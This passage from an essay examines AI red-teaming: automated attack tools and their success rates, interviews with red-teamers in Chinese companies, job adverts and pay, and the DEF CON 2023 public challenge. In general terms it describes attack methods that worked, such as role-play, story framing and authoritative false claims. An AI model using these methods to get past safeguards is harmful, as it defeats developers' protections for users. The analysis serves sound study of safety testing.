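### Craft against automation

Someone who thinks of red-teaming as a search has a reason to automate it, since software can try far more prompts than a person. Srivastava and colleagues argue that manual red-teaming is slow, expensive, inconsistent and hard to repeat often. P3 had helped run a competition that produced more than two million conversations with models, far too many for people to read.

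Inie and colleagues worry about the loss of craft. They compare writing prompts to design, where practitioners learn by trying something, noticing what happens and adjusting. A tester who works this way may realise halfway through that a different failure is more interesting than the one they were looking for. If a program is rewarded only for its original goal, nothing in the reward encourages it to switch to the other failure.

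The researchers are open to automation, however. Inie and Derczynski helped write garak, a program that sends collections of attacks to a model and checks the replies. Inie told Dolan that people in the field would constantly be working out how to carry out and even automate attacks, and that the interview study would make this "faster and more consistent". So she seems to want automated tools to start from what skilled people know.

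By 2026 automated red-teaming could do much more than send a fixed list of prompts. Dreadnode, a security company, has built an agent that takes a goal in ordinary language, then chooses the attacks, runs them, scores the replies and writes the report. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes a test on Meta's Llama Scout in which the agent ran 674 attacks in about three hours without anyone writing code. About 85% succeeded. The company says such work used to take weeks, but this test was limited, and it expects a full assessment to take days. Other systems attack models that can use tools, and test for harmful series of actions, such as a model might take with someone's email, as well as harmful replies.

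Dheekonda and colleagues say that human judgement still matters but has shifted to deciding what to test, how to interpret the findings and how much risk to accept. That is plausible, but they did not compare the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's, so their results show that the agent is fast but not whether a good tester would have found something it missed.

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) trained a model to write attacks and scored the results with garak. The model's success rate rose from about 34% to 85% on the kinds of goal it had trained on, but only from about 21% to 29% on new kinds. Its successful attacks were also slightly less varied than those of an untrained model. Rewarding variety sometimes helped, but it made training unstable, and some of the resulting attackers were very poor.

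Tava measured the narrowing more closely by training an attacking model and a defending model against each other, rewarding the attacker for each successful attack but not for variety. In two of the three runs, the attacks at first became more varied. By the end of all three, the attacker's success rate against the original defender had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points, but its attacks were only about 62% as diverse as at the start. Tava used fairly small models and only one type of reward, so the result doesn't show that automated attackers must become repetitive.

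Human testers can be repetitive too. The early jailbreakers, for example, kept reworking each other's ideas. Tava did not compare the automated attacker with human testers. A fair comparison would give experienced testers and an automated system the same budget, have independent judges group the failures each found, and count the groups instead of the successful attacks.

P11 of the dataset study suggested that experts from other fields define new kinds of harm and that software do most of the searching for them. This would probably improve the datasets, but it would not preserve the skill that Inie and colleagues want to protect, because testers acquire that skill by writing prompts themselves and seeing how the model replies.

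## Inside companies: attackers, evaluators, guards and moderators

Most people who build test datasets work at universities, but a tester inside a company works on a product that somebody else wants to release, often by a fixed date. For *Organization Matters*, Bixuan Ren, EunJeong Cheon and Jianghui Li of Syracuse University interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with those who did. Eight worked at technology companies, including a product manager and engineers who tested their employers' products. Two worked at firms that other companies hired to do red-teaming, five did research at universities, and two worked on government projects.

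More than half of the participants had been red-teaming for less than a year, and only two were women. The researchers excluded two people who tested AI for textile factories because the study was about harm to users, and failures there resulted in defective cloth.

### Four descriptions of the job

The interviewers asked participants how they would describe red-teaming. Four of the answers differ enough to be worth comparing.

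| Participant | Position | Role claimed | Work described |
|---|---|---|---|
| P7 | Tester at an outsourcing firm | Stand-in for a hacker | Feeding models large amounts of false information |
| P9 | Member of a technology company's red team | Evaluator of systems and users | Planning tests, simulating attacks, writing reports |
| P13 | Outside expert on a government project | Something like a content moderator | Trying to make a chatbot use words from a restricted list |
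| P15 | University researcher | Security guard | Asking a model probing questions from a user's point of view |

Ren, Cheon and Li think these answers depend partly on where people work, and P7's answer supports this view best. Outsourced testers attack systems that other companies built, and P7 talked about security flaws in networks and in the parts of a program that users see. P8, the other outsourced tester, described breaking into a system through a backdoor. But P7 also thought about users, and described a survey which found that older people who received false information from an AI system were unlikely to trust it again.

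P9 said he was there "to test the systems and users", which the researchers treat as typical of people employed by technology companies. But P10, who was also on a technology company's red team, described his role as overseeing a list of words. P9 stressed that he wasn't stealing information or doing anything illegal, which was why he found the work meaningful. P7, who played a hacker, could have said the same, so this part of P9's answer probably reflects his own outlook more than his employer's position.

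P13's comparison with "the content moderators on the internet" fits his task of checking whether a chatbot produced forbidden words. P15's image of guarding is harder to explain by his employer, since a university researcher has no product to guard, and the paper doesn't quote the other four researchers using the same image. It is also an odd image for a red team, since guarding is the blue team's job.

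On this evidence, how people described their work seems to depend more on their task than on their type of employer. P9 and P10 worked for similar employers but did different tasks, and they described their work differently. P10 and P13 both talked about watching over content, and they did similar tasks for different employers. Two pairs of people are too few to settle this, and researchers would need to interview several people who did the same task for different employers.

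The paper also describes academic red-teaming as more systematic and more ethically motivated than red-teaming in companies. Its main example is P12's enthusiasm for constitutional AI, a method of training a model to follow written principles. But enthusiasm for a training method is weak evidence of how P12 or other academics attack models.

### What the organisation lets testers find

P10's employer, a large social media platform, used a model to write comments under people's posts. P10 and three colleagues each took a quarter of a list of keywords and checked that the model did not use them. They met to coordinate, but discussed only the assigned words and had no broader goal. A check like this would catch a slur but miss a "Congratulations!" under the announcement of a death, because no word in it is offensive.

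P13 worked from a list of four to five thousand terms, compiled by government agencies and by firms that monitor online content and public opinion. He wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat the terms. His manager told him to use his imagination and to avoid any method that people had already documented online. The manager assumed the engineers would have fixed those, but that also needed testing, because a fix can fail or stop working after a later update.

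Lists like these suit an organisation that has to answer to a regulator for particular words. Every interview took place in China, so the study can't show how common such lists are elsewhere.

Some participants both attacked a system and helped repair it. P11 worked on an app that let people try on clothes and make-up virtually. Her team divided the app into areas, attacked them, and worked out where and how to fix the problems. P9's day ended with a report that suggested improvements to other departments. The researchers describe both as a blurring of red and blue roles, but P11 is the better example because reports like P9's were not new. The Pentagon's advisers had already expected red teams to help defenders improve.

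Sharing the work has a drawback, according to P5. Testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for bugs that follow from that training, so they try attacks their colleagues have already prepared for. An outsider who knows nothing about the training may waste time on hopeless attacks, but may also try something the developers never considered.

Timing limits testers too. Eleven participants described testing that started only after developers had built the software, and four described testing that came just before release. By then developers can easily fix a badly worded reply, but fixing a problem in the design of the whole system can delay the product by months.

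Few participants used research on real users to decide what to look for. When interviewers asked whom they were trying to protect, P8 mentioned people who easily believe others, P17 mentioned teenagers, and P11 said only her platform's customers. P7's company did recruit users, but as attackers, placing particularly aggressive ones among the professional testers to cause disruption.

P14, who worked on an AI system for psychological therapy, gave the best example of how contact with users can reveal problems that a list of forbidden words would not. Psychologists had advised his team and supplied sound questionnaires, but users were confused or annoyed when the questions came from an AI. They also lost patience with long questionnaires, so the team shortened them. When a user showed signs of distress during testing, the team offered to talk in person and arranged for a counsellor to follow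 up.

Eleven of the 15 people in the main round of interviews had high expectations of automated tools but did not rely on the ones available, which they called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. P10 thought that software lacked the emotional capacity to understand harmful content. P7, however, had ChatGPT rewrite each piece of false information in several ways because convincing examples were scarce, and his whole team adopted the method. He said the red team then began to lead the exercises that the blue team had previously led.

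The distrust may already be out of date, because automated attackers have improved quickly. In its job advertisement *Researcher, Automated Red Teaming*, OpenAI asks for experience in building automated tests that run continuously. P12, whose view of the tools has held up better, said that experts from different fields would have to supply the first examples and principles in any area that had none, and that software could learn from those.

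### Letting the blue team win

*Organization Matters* names three ways an organisation can weaken its own red team: resistance, inertia and "mediocracy". "Mediocracy" here means settling for a mediocre standard of safety, not its usual sense of rule by mediocre people.

Suppose a shop's chatbot sometimes invents refund rules. In a case of inertia, the testers never ask about refunds because they only test what they have tested before. In a case of resistance, the testers find the problem, but a manager refuses to fix it because the fix would delay the launch. In a case of mediocracy, the company corrects only the few false answers that could lead to a fine. Customers get wrong answers in all three cases, but the remedies differ. More imaginative testers would help with inertia but not with resistance.

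P8 gave the fullest account of resistance. His team tested weather-prediction software and got it to invent disaster reports, then added entertaining touches. The company's leaders liked the reports and thought they might work as social media promotion. The team also got in through a backdoor and paused the weather sensors connected to the AI, which exposed an architectural weakness that the defenders, or blue team, couldn't fix. The leaders were furious and ordered the team to stop. P8 said the leaders "want the blue team to win."

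P7 had a similar experience. On the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the team should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later. P11 said a running joke at her company was that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides, although in her case the pressure came from results that fell short of Apple's App Store standards.

Both accounts of pressure to lose come from the two outsourced testers. A firm that wants another contract has a reason not to embarrass its client, so the pressure may come from the employer's position. But neither man gave that as the reason, and the paper calls the people who were angry with P8 "leaders" in one place and "clients" in another. The difference matters because a client who stops a test is refusing results it has paid for, while a tester's own manager may be protecting the next sale.

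The evidence for inertia comes mainly from P5's remarks about knowing the developers too well and from P13, whose manager said to avoid published methods. "Inertia" is an odd word for a request for originality, but the researchers argue that the instruction still kept testers away from attacks that might have worked.

P3, an engineer at an online shopping company, was unusually frank about mediocracy. She said violations were common in the industry and regulators were unlikely to single her company out, so it put shareholders first. It would avoid being the worst at compliance but "aim to be the second least" compliant. She thought the safest company would give its customers a worse experience. She added that leading firms such as Microsoft and Baidu could afford to spend more on security, while companies trying to catch up cared about avoiding mistakes and keeping their users. This is one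 engineer's view of one market, though she had no obvious reason to invent such an unflattering account.

### Who gets the least valued work

The attackers were often junior. P7 said that on one government project, six junior testers faced a blue team of 17 senior engineers. P4's red team consisted of four part-time interns. An intern needs some confidence to tell a senior engineer that the design is wrong, especially if the engineer has already disagreed.

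Ren, Cheon and Li say that red teams are consistently small, but their participants reported teams of up to 50 people. The imbalance in seniority explains why testers felt weak better than team size does, at least where participants described such an imbalance.

At P3's company, men at first did most of the testing for AI-generated pornography. Some complained of its effects on them and moved to other work or left. Managers considered women more stable and less likely to quit, and gradually gave them all of this testing. P3 said that any woman who joined as a red-teamer would now end up doing it. P16, a man at a university, explained the pattern by saying that the technology came from Western countries where people see women as more open about sex, but this doesn't explain why a manager in China would assign the task to women.

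The account of reassignment shows how a task can become women's work without anyone announcing a rule, because each man who left made the next assignment seem like common sense. It comes from one woman at one company, so it doesn't show how widespread the practice is.

### Content moderation again?

P13 compared red-teamers to content moderators because of his daily tasks, while Gillespie and colleagues base the comparison on how companies organise both kinds of work. They argue that AI companies are repeating the history of social media platforms, which hid both their value judgements and the people who applied them.

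At first, platforms had their own engineers and other employees decide what to remove, often by the rule "Feel bad? Take it down". These employees did not resemble the platforms' users around the world, and they tended to underestimate the harm done to women and minorities. The platforms then moved much of the work to contractors, often overseas, who had less protection and signed agreements not to talk about it. AI red teams look for many of the same things, such as hate speech, graphic violence and encouragement of self-harm. They too began with lists of harms they had written themselves. When OpenAI tested GPT-4, it consulted more than 50 outside experts, but most came from cybersecurity or from trust and safety, the departments that handle abuse on platforms.

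Gillespie and his co-authors, who all work at Microsoft Research, draw on their earlier studies of related work in this essay. They say it isn't based on any particular piece of empirical research or on internal information from Microsoft. They can therefore identify a resemblance, but other evidence is needed to show how far it goes.

Zhang, Milton and colleagues agree in *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024) that red-teaming relies on a mix of employees, contractors, volunteers and crowd workers, and that confidentiality agreements hide much of the work. Their group included the founder of Microsoft's AI red team and the person who led red-teaming at OpenAI, so some people in charge of the work share the concern. But it also included three of the four people who wrote the essay, so the paper is weak independent support.

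The Chinese interviews provide better support. P10 and P13 applied word lists that other people had chosen, and neither described having a say in what went on them. P3 mentioned "a massive, third-party team" that labelled harmful content for compliance. Something similar happens in the United States, where Surge AI hires contractors to train models such as Anthropic's Claude. Futurism describes the company's safety guidelines, which the magazine *Inc.* had uncovered. The guidelines, which few users of the chatbot would know existed, covered subjects such as medical advice, hate speech and violence, and left contractors responsible for difficult decisions about how a chatbot should behave.

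The comparison works less well for the work itself. Moderators judge other people's posts. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) points out that red-teamers have to simulate harmful content as well as look at it, which can cause its own psychological strain. A moderator may misjudge a harmful post, but a user may still report it, whereas if a tester never thinks of a certain kind of question, the model's bad answer doesn't exist yet and nobody can report it. Choosing what to try is therefore the most important value judgement in red-teaming.

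Moderators can also usually get a post removed by deciding that it breaks the rules. Testers lack that power. P8's testing team, for example, was ordered to stop looking after it found a serious flaw.

Gillespie and his co-authors doubt that software will ever take over the work entirely, because the judgements are contentious and the standards keep changing. They also worry that partial automation will make the remaining human work easier to ignore. P5 described such a case, in which people at his organisation labelled harmful content to train the tools that were supposed to spare people from labelling it. He compared this to the chicken and the egg. The argument about judgement seems right, but a company could automate nearly all its attacks and need only a small group to decide what counts as a failure.

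### How one company describes its method

Scale AI, which tests models for AI developers, businesses and governments, has described how it divides this judgement into steps. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, say that people skilled in attacking computer systems try to get a model to help them do so. Before anyone starts, the company writes the scoring rules and lists what it will test, in this case eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate.

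Graders give each conversation two scores, one for what the user asked for and one for how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm. They score the request before reading the reply, because a request looks worse after a dangerous reply and better after a harmless one. The two scores together determine how serious the finding is. For example, if a model writes a working program that scans for weaknesses, Scale rates the problem as medium if the user was examining their own software, but as critical if the request identified someone else's system to attack.

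The method combines P7's role with P9's, since the testers attack and the graders evaluate. It also avoids a weakness of keyword lists. An explanation of ransomware, a program that locks files until the owner pays, may contain the same words as a working copy, even though only the working copy can lock a hospital's records. Scale also counts a model's refusal of a legitimate request as a failure, which a tester thinking only of intruders could easily overlook.

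People remain essential in this account. In September 2026 Scale sent six models 1,849 prompts, all written by people, and used a language model to judge the replies. A model with freely downloadable weights did worst, giving harmful replies to 44% of the prompts, while the two best models did so for less than 1%. When Scale tests a model as a coding agent, which writes and runs programs, human experts judge whether the result is dangerous.

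Scale sells this service, so its account describes the method at its best. It doesn't say what happens when a client dislikes a finding.

### Security engineers and storytellers

Job advertisements are also written by the companies, but unlike an essay or a blog post, they affect who applies. A company that describes red-teaming as security work will attract different applicants from one that describes it as storytelling.

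Anthropic's job advert *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026) requires experience in penetration testing, red-teaming or application security. Candidates need a public body of work, such as blog posts or security flaws listed in the standard public catalogue. They also need experience of jailbreaking models, but the job extends well beyond chat to payment fraud, account manipulation, and attacks that combine several weaknesses, as a real criminal's might.

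OpenAI's *Red Team Specialist* requires applicants to have depth in either cybersecurity or model evaluation, enough knowledge of the other field to work with its specialists, the ability to write code, and an "attacker mindset". Part of the job is to distinguish policy breaches from things that would really help an attacker, given what attackers can already get elsewhere. OpenAI thus combines the roles of hacker and evaluator in one job, whereas the participants in China tended to claim one or the other.

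A third kind of job is for subject experts. OpenAI's advertisement for a *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* requires at least eight years of technical work on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The specialist chooses test scenarios, reviews findings and runs a programme that pays outside researchers for biological findings. Gillespie and his co-authors had complained that companies' incentives did not reward expertise outside engineering. This job is an exception, though it calls for expertise in weapons and disease, and their complaint also covered expertise in history, language and culture.

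July AI, a San Francisco start-up that supplies data to AI developers, wanted almost the opposite. In late 2025 it advertised for "creative storytellers" to write stories and dialogues that would trick a model, and it required no previous experience in technology. The next version of the advertisement, *Use Your Creativity to Make a Frontier AI Model Safer*, still put writers first but also listed security specialists and prompt engineers as suitable applicants. The company now required five sample attacks instead of two. Not all of them had to work, because it was looking mainly for qualities such as creativity and persistence.

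The duties are more alike than the wording suggests. July AI's storytellers had to follow exact criteria for each attack and write what is in effect a security bug report, with steps to reproduce the attack, a severity rating and a suggested fix. Anthropic's engineers have to invent "creative attack scenarios". The companies differ most in what they accept as proof of skill. Anthropic wants flaws that a candidate has already found, while July AI wanted to see a few attempts.

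Other recruiters mix the two descriptions. Claru's *AI Safety Red Teamer* (2026) tells applicants to think of themselves as security researchers for AI behaviour, and asks for creative and sometimes uncomfortable prompts. Alignerr's *AI Red Team Tester* says that it "isn't a traditional tech role. It's a thinking role", for people who enjoy puzzles and loopholes. Mercor's *AI Safety Red Teamer* accepts degrees in journalism or psychology alongside computer science, but requires five years of professional experience. Another Mercor advertisement lists acting as a useful background, which would help a tester play a convincing fraudster.

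At the lower end of the market, HireArt's *AI Red Teaming Generalist* is an entry-level job at an unnamed AI developer for strong writers and analytical thinkers. It pays $61,360 a year. Listiller's *Technical Writers Needed (Remote)* almost certainly describes the same job. It lists pay of $29.50 an hour, which is also $61,360 a year for 40 hours a week over 52 weeks.

| Employer or recruiter | Main requirement | Advertised pay |
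|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Security testing and a public record of it | $320,000–405,000 a year |
| OpenAI (cyber) | Security or model evaluation, and coding | $198,000–320,000 a year, plus equity |
| OpenAI (biosafety) | Eight years of technical experience | $158,400–320,000 a year, plus equity |
| Mercor | Five years' experience in one of several fields | $70–84 an hour |
| Claru | Creative and systematic probing | $65–85 an hour |
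| Alignerr | Curiosity and adversarial thinking | $40–120 an hour |
| July AI | Writing and storytelling | $30–50 an hour |
| HireArt | Writing and analysis, entry level | $29.50 an hour |

Anthropic's lowest salary works out at about $154 an hour for a 40-hour week, roughly five times July AI's lowest rate. Differences in seniority, length and security of employment could each explain much of that gap, so it doesn't show that companies value hackers more than storytellers. Among the hourly contracts, Claru compares the work to security research but pays no more than Mercor, whose advertisement welcomes journalists. On another page, July AI offered up to $70 an hour for much the same work. Pay seems to follow experience and the type of contract at least as closely as it follows how the job is described.

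An hourly rate is also a poor guide to a contractor's total earnings. July AI's project was to last three or four weeks, at 10 to 40 hours a week, so a tester could have made anywhere from $900 to $8,000. Mercor says it may shorten projects or end them early.

These rates bear on the comparison with content moderation, which many contractors do for low pay. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the trade union Communications Workers of America and the campaign group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States who do many kinds of work on AI systems. Their median wage was $15 an hour. Even the lowest-paid red-teaming job in the table pays nearly twice that. But two-thirds of the workers surveyed spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for time when none were available. If a tester on $30 an hour waited one unpaid hour for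 every two paid ones, the real rate would be $20. The advertisements give no information about how much waiting to expect.

### Training

July AI recommended an online module called "Red Team – Beginner" to applicants new to the work, and expected the sample attacks after that. Mercor's *AI Security Analyst Remote $111/hr* (2026) has testers follow taxonomies and playbooks, which presumably teach them the job as well as keeping their results consistent. A storyteller who learns from a playbook may end up like P10 with his keywords, depending on how much the playbook leaves open.

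Zhang and colleagues planned a broader introduction for a workshop of researchers and practitioners. Participants would start with the guessing game Gandalf. They would then work in groups by expertise, such as fairness or mental health, try to produce harmful behaviour in a widely used chatbot, and write a one-page report. The second exercise is much closer to what a company needs from an expert, because participants have to decide for themselves what counts as harm, whereas Gandalf has one right answer.

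Many contractors get less preparation than this. In the survey by Communications Workers of America, 87% of the data workers said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. A freelancer who wrote about the work for The Spinoff was better prepared, earning US$350 for seven or eight hours of training in rating models' replies for accuracy, style and safety. Both accounts cover data work in general, so red-teamers' training may be better or worse.

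Companies rarely advertise for ordinary users to test chatbots, but *Do Chatbots Fill You With Rage?* (Shibu, 2026) describes one that did. Memvid, a start-up, offered $800 for a day of "bullying" chatbots about what they had forgotten. Applicants needed no qualifications, only a long history of disappointment with technology and the patience to ask the same question four times. The job was partly a publicity stunt, since the company planned to film the day. Still, someone who just wants a correct answer and keeps failing to get one may notice faults that hackers and storytellers aren't looking for.

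## Public events and prize contests: critical inquiry, education or competition

Organisers of public events have less time than an employer to explain red-teaming. They may have only a few minutes with each visitor and a queue outside, so they need a task that a stranger can start straight away. Singh and colleagues observed three such events between August 2023 and February 2024, and six of their interviewees had taken part in one. The researchers found that most red-teaming of generative AI follows the same four steps. Someone gathers a group of critical thinkers, gives them access to the system, invites them to identify or provoke bad behaviour, and analyses the results.

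The third step usually means typing prompts, and people with military, security or disinformation experience often miss the older habit of questioning a whole organisation and its plans.

### Prompting a model or questioning an organisation

Singh and colleagues write that established red teams use three kinds of method. In alternative analysis, a person or team builds the strongest case against the accepted view. In a simulation, people act out an attack or a failure. In a pre-mortem, for example, participants assume that the plan has failed and work out why. A vulnerability probe tests the real system under hostile or unusual conditions. Prompting a chatbot is a vulnerability probe, so an event with only prompting leaves out the other two methods.

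The researchers cite a legal case that illustrates the difference. Jake Moffatt booked flights with Air Canada in November 2022 after his grandmother died. The airline's chatbot wrongly told him he could claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards, and a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable. A tester asking the chatbot about fares might have caught the error. A red team in the older sense would also have asked who checked the chatbot's information when the rules changed, and what staff should do if a customer had relied on a wrong answer. A good devil's advocate might also have warned the airline that it would sound bad to argue, as it did, that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website.

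Will, a cybersecurity practitioner, argued bluntly for the broader conception, saying that his job as a red-teamer "was not to attack models" but to tell an organisation that it needed a risk assessment. Ryan, who worked on the security of generative AI, wanted to know who had made a model, what it would be connected to and whether somebody could replace it with another. Gregory Fontenot, who once ran the US military's red-team school, advised people who hear the words "best practices" to run for their lives, because the *Titanic* had best practices too. On this view, red teams ought to question routines, and working through a standard list of prompts is itself a routine.

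But an organisation can have careful procedures and still release a model that does something nobody foresaw. Developers can't read all the text they train a model on, and they often don't know what customers will use it for. Jasmine, who worked on AI safety at a company, said red-teaming made up for the lack of good tests for generative models. Prompting also lets people use knowledge that a security team is unlikely to have. GNAReddy, a community college student, asked a model about her small home town in India and got a general answer with no details, a gap that a review of the developer's procedures would probably have missed.

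Practitioners also disagreed about who is qualified to red-team. Zhì, an expert on AI governance, complained that companies were recruiting testers "off the street" and asked why anyone should trust their results. Grace, an expert in auditing algorithms, thought specialists like herself were less representative of the people who would use the tools. They were probably thinking of different failures, since specialists are more likely to know how a system breaks and ordinary users are more likely to ask what others like them will ask.

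Prompting can show that a model fails but not that it is safe, which is why Paras, who did red-teaming for his company, compared it to a COVID-19 antigen test. Questioning an organisation's staff and examining its plans may explain why failures get through, but no company is likely to give two thousand strangers that access. Public events may therefore concentrate on prompting for practical reasons, whatever their organisers believe red-teaming should be.

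Singh and colleagues found that people who, like Moffatt, worked on harm to ordinary users paid less attention to simulation and other broader methods than people who worked on deliberate attacks.

### DEF CON, August 2023

The best-known public event took place in Las Vegas at DEF CON, the largest annual computer-security conference. AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, a retrospective by one of the organisers, traces the idea to a demonstration at the previous year's conference, where a visitor typed "good nurses" into an image generator and got indecent pictures. The organiser thought this illustrated the biggest risk of generative AI, that a model may respond to an innocent request with something harmful.

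After ChatGPT's release, people publicised so many failures that AI companies saw the organisers as another source of trouble, and by the end of January 2023 the organisers had decided to cancel the event. A successful trial with students in March and support from the White House brought the companies back. The organisers dropped image generators because disturbing pictures affect people more than text does. They also had a therapist on call, but nobody asked for one.

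The event drew 2,244 people over two and a half days, according to the organisers' press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* (Business Wire). They included 220 community college students and others from organisations that rarely get an early say in new technology. Participants had 50 minutes to complete as many of 21 challenges as they could, using models from eight developers. The organisers hid which developer had made each model.

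The table lists some of the challenges. The right-hand column is inferred from the wording of the tasks, because the published descriptions do not include the judges' criteria.

| What participants had to make the model do | What a judge would have to decide |
|---|---|
| Reveal a hidden credit card number | Whether the number matches |
| Get a calculation wrong | Whether the answer is wrong |
| Insist that an invented place exists | Whether the model presents the place as real |
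| Claim a qualification, such as being a licensed therapist | Whether the claim could do harm |
| Give false information about a political event | Whether it is false and could influence opinion |
| Say that a certain group of people is less valuable | Whether the model asserts this or only describes the prejudice |

Participants submitted the conversations they thought had worked, and a panel of independent judges reviewed the successful ones and awarded points. The top three scorers each won a graphics card worth about $4,500. Cody Ho, a Stanford computer science student, came first with 510 points. He said that learning how the attacks work was important, but that he also found it "just really fun".

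Judging was harder than it looks from the scoreboard. At a trial at Howard University a few weeks earlier, the AI Village organiser couldn't grade several submissions because he lacked the cultural background to understand them. The organisers concluded that one person could do the first sorting but final grading needed several people.

*AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, a policy brief by Friedler, Singh and colleagues, gives a team of observers' account of the event. The space was always full. Judges accepted about half of all submissions, but this isn't the models' failure rate, because people had no reason to submit conversations in which the model behaved well.

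The observers also pointed out that the organisers had fixed the challenges in advance, so participants could not report a kind of failure the organisers hadn't thought of. For this reason, some participants said the exercise wasn't red-teaming at all. The organisers had deliberately chosen the format, known in computer security as capture the flag, in which players pick puzzles from a board and score points for solving them. It lets beginners and experts play side by side. A medical-device lab that had partly inspired the event instead gave hackers the equipment and asked them to find whatever they could.

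Paras saw the same trade-off in his own work. A list of ten known problems gives testers a place to start, but they tend to fall back on it even when told to look further.

### What the organisers learned

Press accounts of the results differed. CyberScoop reported wide gaps in the models' safety systems, while ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* reported that chatbots were rather hard to trick. Both can be true because the challenges varied so much. According to AI Village, a single message could get any of the models to give a wrong calculation or reveal the credit card number.

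OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the main findings of the organisers' report, published the same year. The most successful strategies were hard to tell apart from ordinary prompting. Asking for a story or a role-play often worked, and so did speaking with authority about a subject, after which a model might agree with something false. The organisers concluded that users could do the same by accident, since people naturally tell a chatbot about themselves and their beliefs.

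This finding makes it harder to distinguish attacking a model from using one. Moffatt might have got his wrong answer much as a player trying to win points for misinformation would. However, everyone at DEF CON was trying to make the models fail, so the event can't show how often people make them fail by accident. The organisers also found that models mostly matched the harmfulness of what the user wrote, and sometimes calmed things down. They did not make aggressive users more extreme.

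The data do not support a fair ranking of companies, because some supplied research models with little safety training and others supplied complete services with extra protections.

Conversations averaged 10.29 turns, but accepted ones averaged 8.68. AI Village advises organisers to limit the number of turns in the easier challenges, so that players try many different openings instead of persisting in one long conversation. A limit may well produce more varied attempts, but the averages are weak evidence for this advice. Players can stop once they succeed and tend to continue while they are failing, so long conversations may result from failure rather than cause it.

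CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes the next year's event as less flashy and more procedural, aimed at simulating a realistic evaluation. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, written by the winner of the prize for the best single submission, explains that participants were now looking for major flaws, not one-off jailbreaks. The organisers had moved a little closer to critical inquiry by changing what participants could win a prize for.

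### Is the public being protected or used?

Singh and colleagues ask whether the public at such events is "an object being secured, or a resource being used". Samantha, who helped organise one, took the first view. She said that people don't care about the details of how AI is developed and "just want to be protected", and that red-teamers can help protect them.

But participants in a public event do some of the protective work themselves, by producing thousands of examples of failure that a developer can use to test or train its next model. Zuri, a community college student who took part at DEF CON, valued the chance to make AI development fairer but worried that the companies were "just harvesting data" while looking generous. She was also concerned about privacy, with some reason. AI Village admits that a hurried repair to the login system put participants' email addresses and passwords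 into URLs, which were then recorded in security logs. The organisers then removed the passwords from their logs.

Amari, another student at the event, was much more enthusiastic and wanted more people from the Black community to take part so that they would not fall behind children who already use chatbots for homework. Gavin, a cybersecurity practitioner, thought a participant who could make a model output anything might learn not to trust it. These outcomes would benefit the public even if companies fixed none of the flaws that participants found.

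Singh and colleagues see an imbalance of power because the public evaluates systems only after they are finished and has little influence over what companies build. They compare this to the button for reporting a post on social media, which reduces a complicated objection to a label. Companies also often failed to report back to participants. David, an academic who had taken part in a red-teaming exercise, heard that the developers might use his group's prompts to update their filters, but never found out whether they had.

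Participants had different roles at the other two events the researchers observed. In January 2024, the AI Democracy Projects asked election officials and experts to compare five models' answers to the same election questions and rate them for accuracy, bias, completeness and harm. The following month, an event in the Greenwood district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, combined testing with practical use. One task was to plan a business launch with a model's help. One participant asked about the oral history of Oscarville, a Black neighbourhood in Georgia that now lies under an artificial lake, and the model could not answer.

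Whistledown, who attended the Greenwood event, thought it was too advanced for a room of beginners and compared it to giving caviar to a baby. So an event that puts participants' own concerns first can still teach them badly.

DEF CON served its participants, who got instruction, company and an enjoyable hour, but it also used them to give developers evidence about their products. The organisers released the data to outside researchers too, so the developers were not the only ones to benefit. The complaint that developers use the public would be much weaker if developers told participants what had changed as a result and asked for their views early enough to build something else.

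### Points and prizes

A contest turns red-teaming into a game with a winner. The format suits an activity that many early testers already did for fun, but the contest's rules now determine which failures are worth finding.

Public contests in attacking AI systems are older than ChatGPT. A month-long online contest at DEF CON in 2022 attracted more than 3,000 participants from over 70 countries, according to NVIDIA's *Improving Machine Learning Security Skills at a DEF CON Competition*. Its 22 challenges were mostly about machine-learning security, such as corrupting a model's training data, and needed more technical knowledge than chatting does. One went unsolved until the organisers released hints that narrowed the search from over 800 billion combinations. Contest organisers can give hints because they know the solution, but a company tester has no such help and may be looking for a flaw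 that doesn't exist.

GSMA's *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, a set of rules from the mobile operators' trade association, shows how scoring can encourage players to look for minor failures instead of serious ones. Players choose tasks in 25-minute sessions, and a submission succeeds if two of three judges approve it. The player with the most successes ranks highest, and the success rate breaks ties. Suppose one player gets a model to make eight small factual errors, while another spends the whole contest on a single conversation in which the model encourages a distressed teenager to stop eating. The first player ranks higher, with eight successes to one, even though the second found the failure that a developer would most want to know about.

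Organisers can give harder tasks more points. In an earlier AI Village contest, all the easy challenges together were worth less than one hard one. But harmful outputs can be easy to elicit. The innocent request for pictures of nurses, which had helped to inspire the DEF CON event, required no skill.

Some contests set a target that is easy to check. Singh and colleagues mention a worldwide competition in which players had to make models produce the phrase "I have been PWNED", hacker slang for a defeat. Software can recognise the phrase without argument among judges. Because the phrase is harmless, success shows only that a player can control the output, and somebody else still has to work out what harm that control could do.

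Scores also leave out much of what makes a test useful. Players seldom get points for explaining why an attack worked, checking whether it works again or suggesting a repair. Fifty sensible attempts that fail are evidence that a model resists some kind of attack, but they earn nothing. Contestants also have a reason to keep a good idea secret until the prizes are gone, whereas the early testers constantly borrowed each other's ideas. Paying for each success can also discourage useful work. Singh and colleagues describe crowdworkers for Anthropic who saved time by reusing one attack as a template and changing a word or two, with little thought about whether the results were useful.

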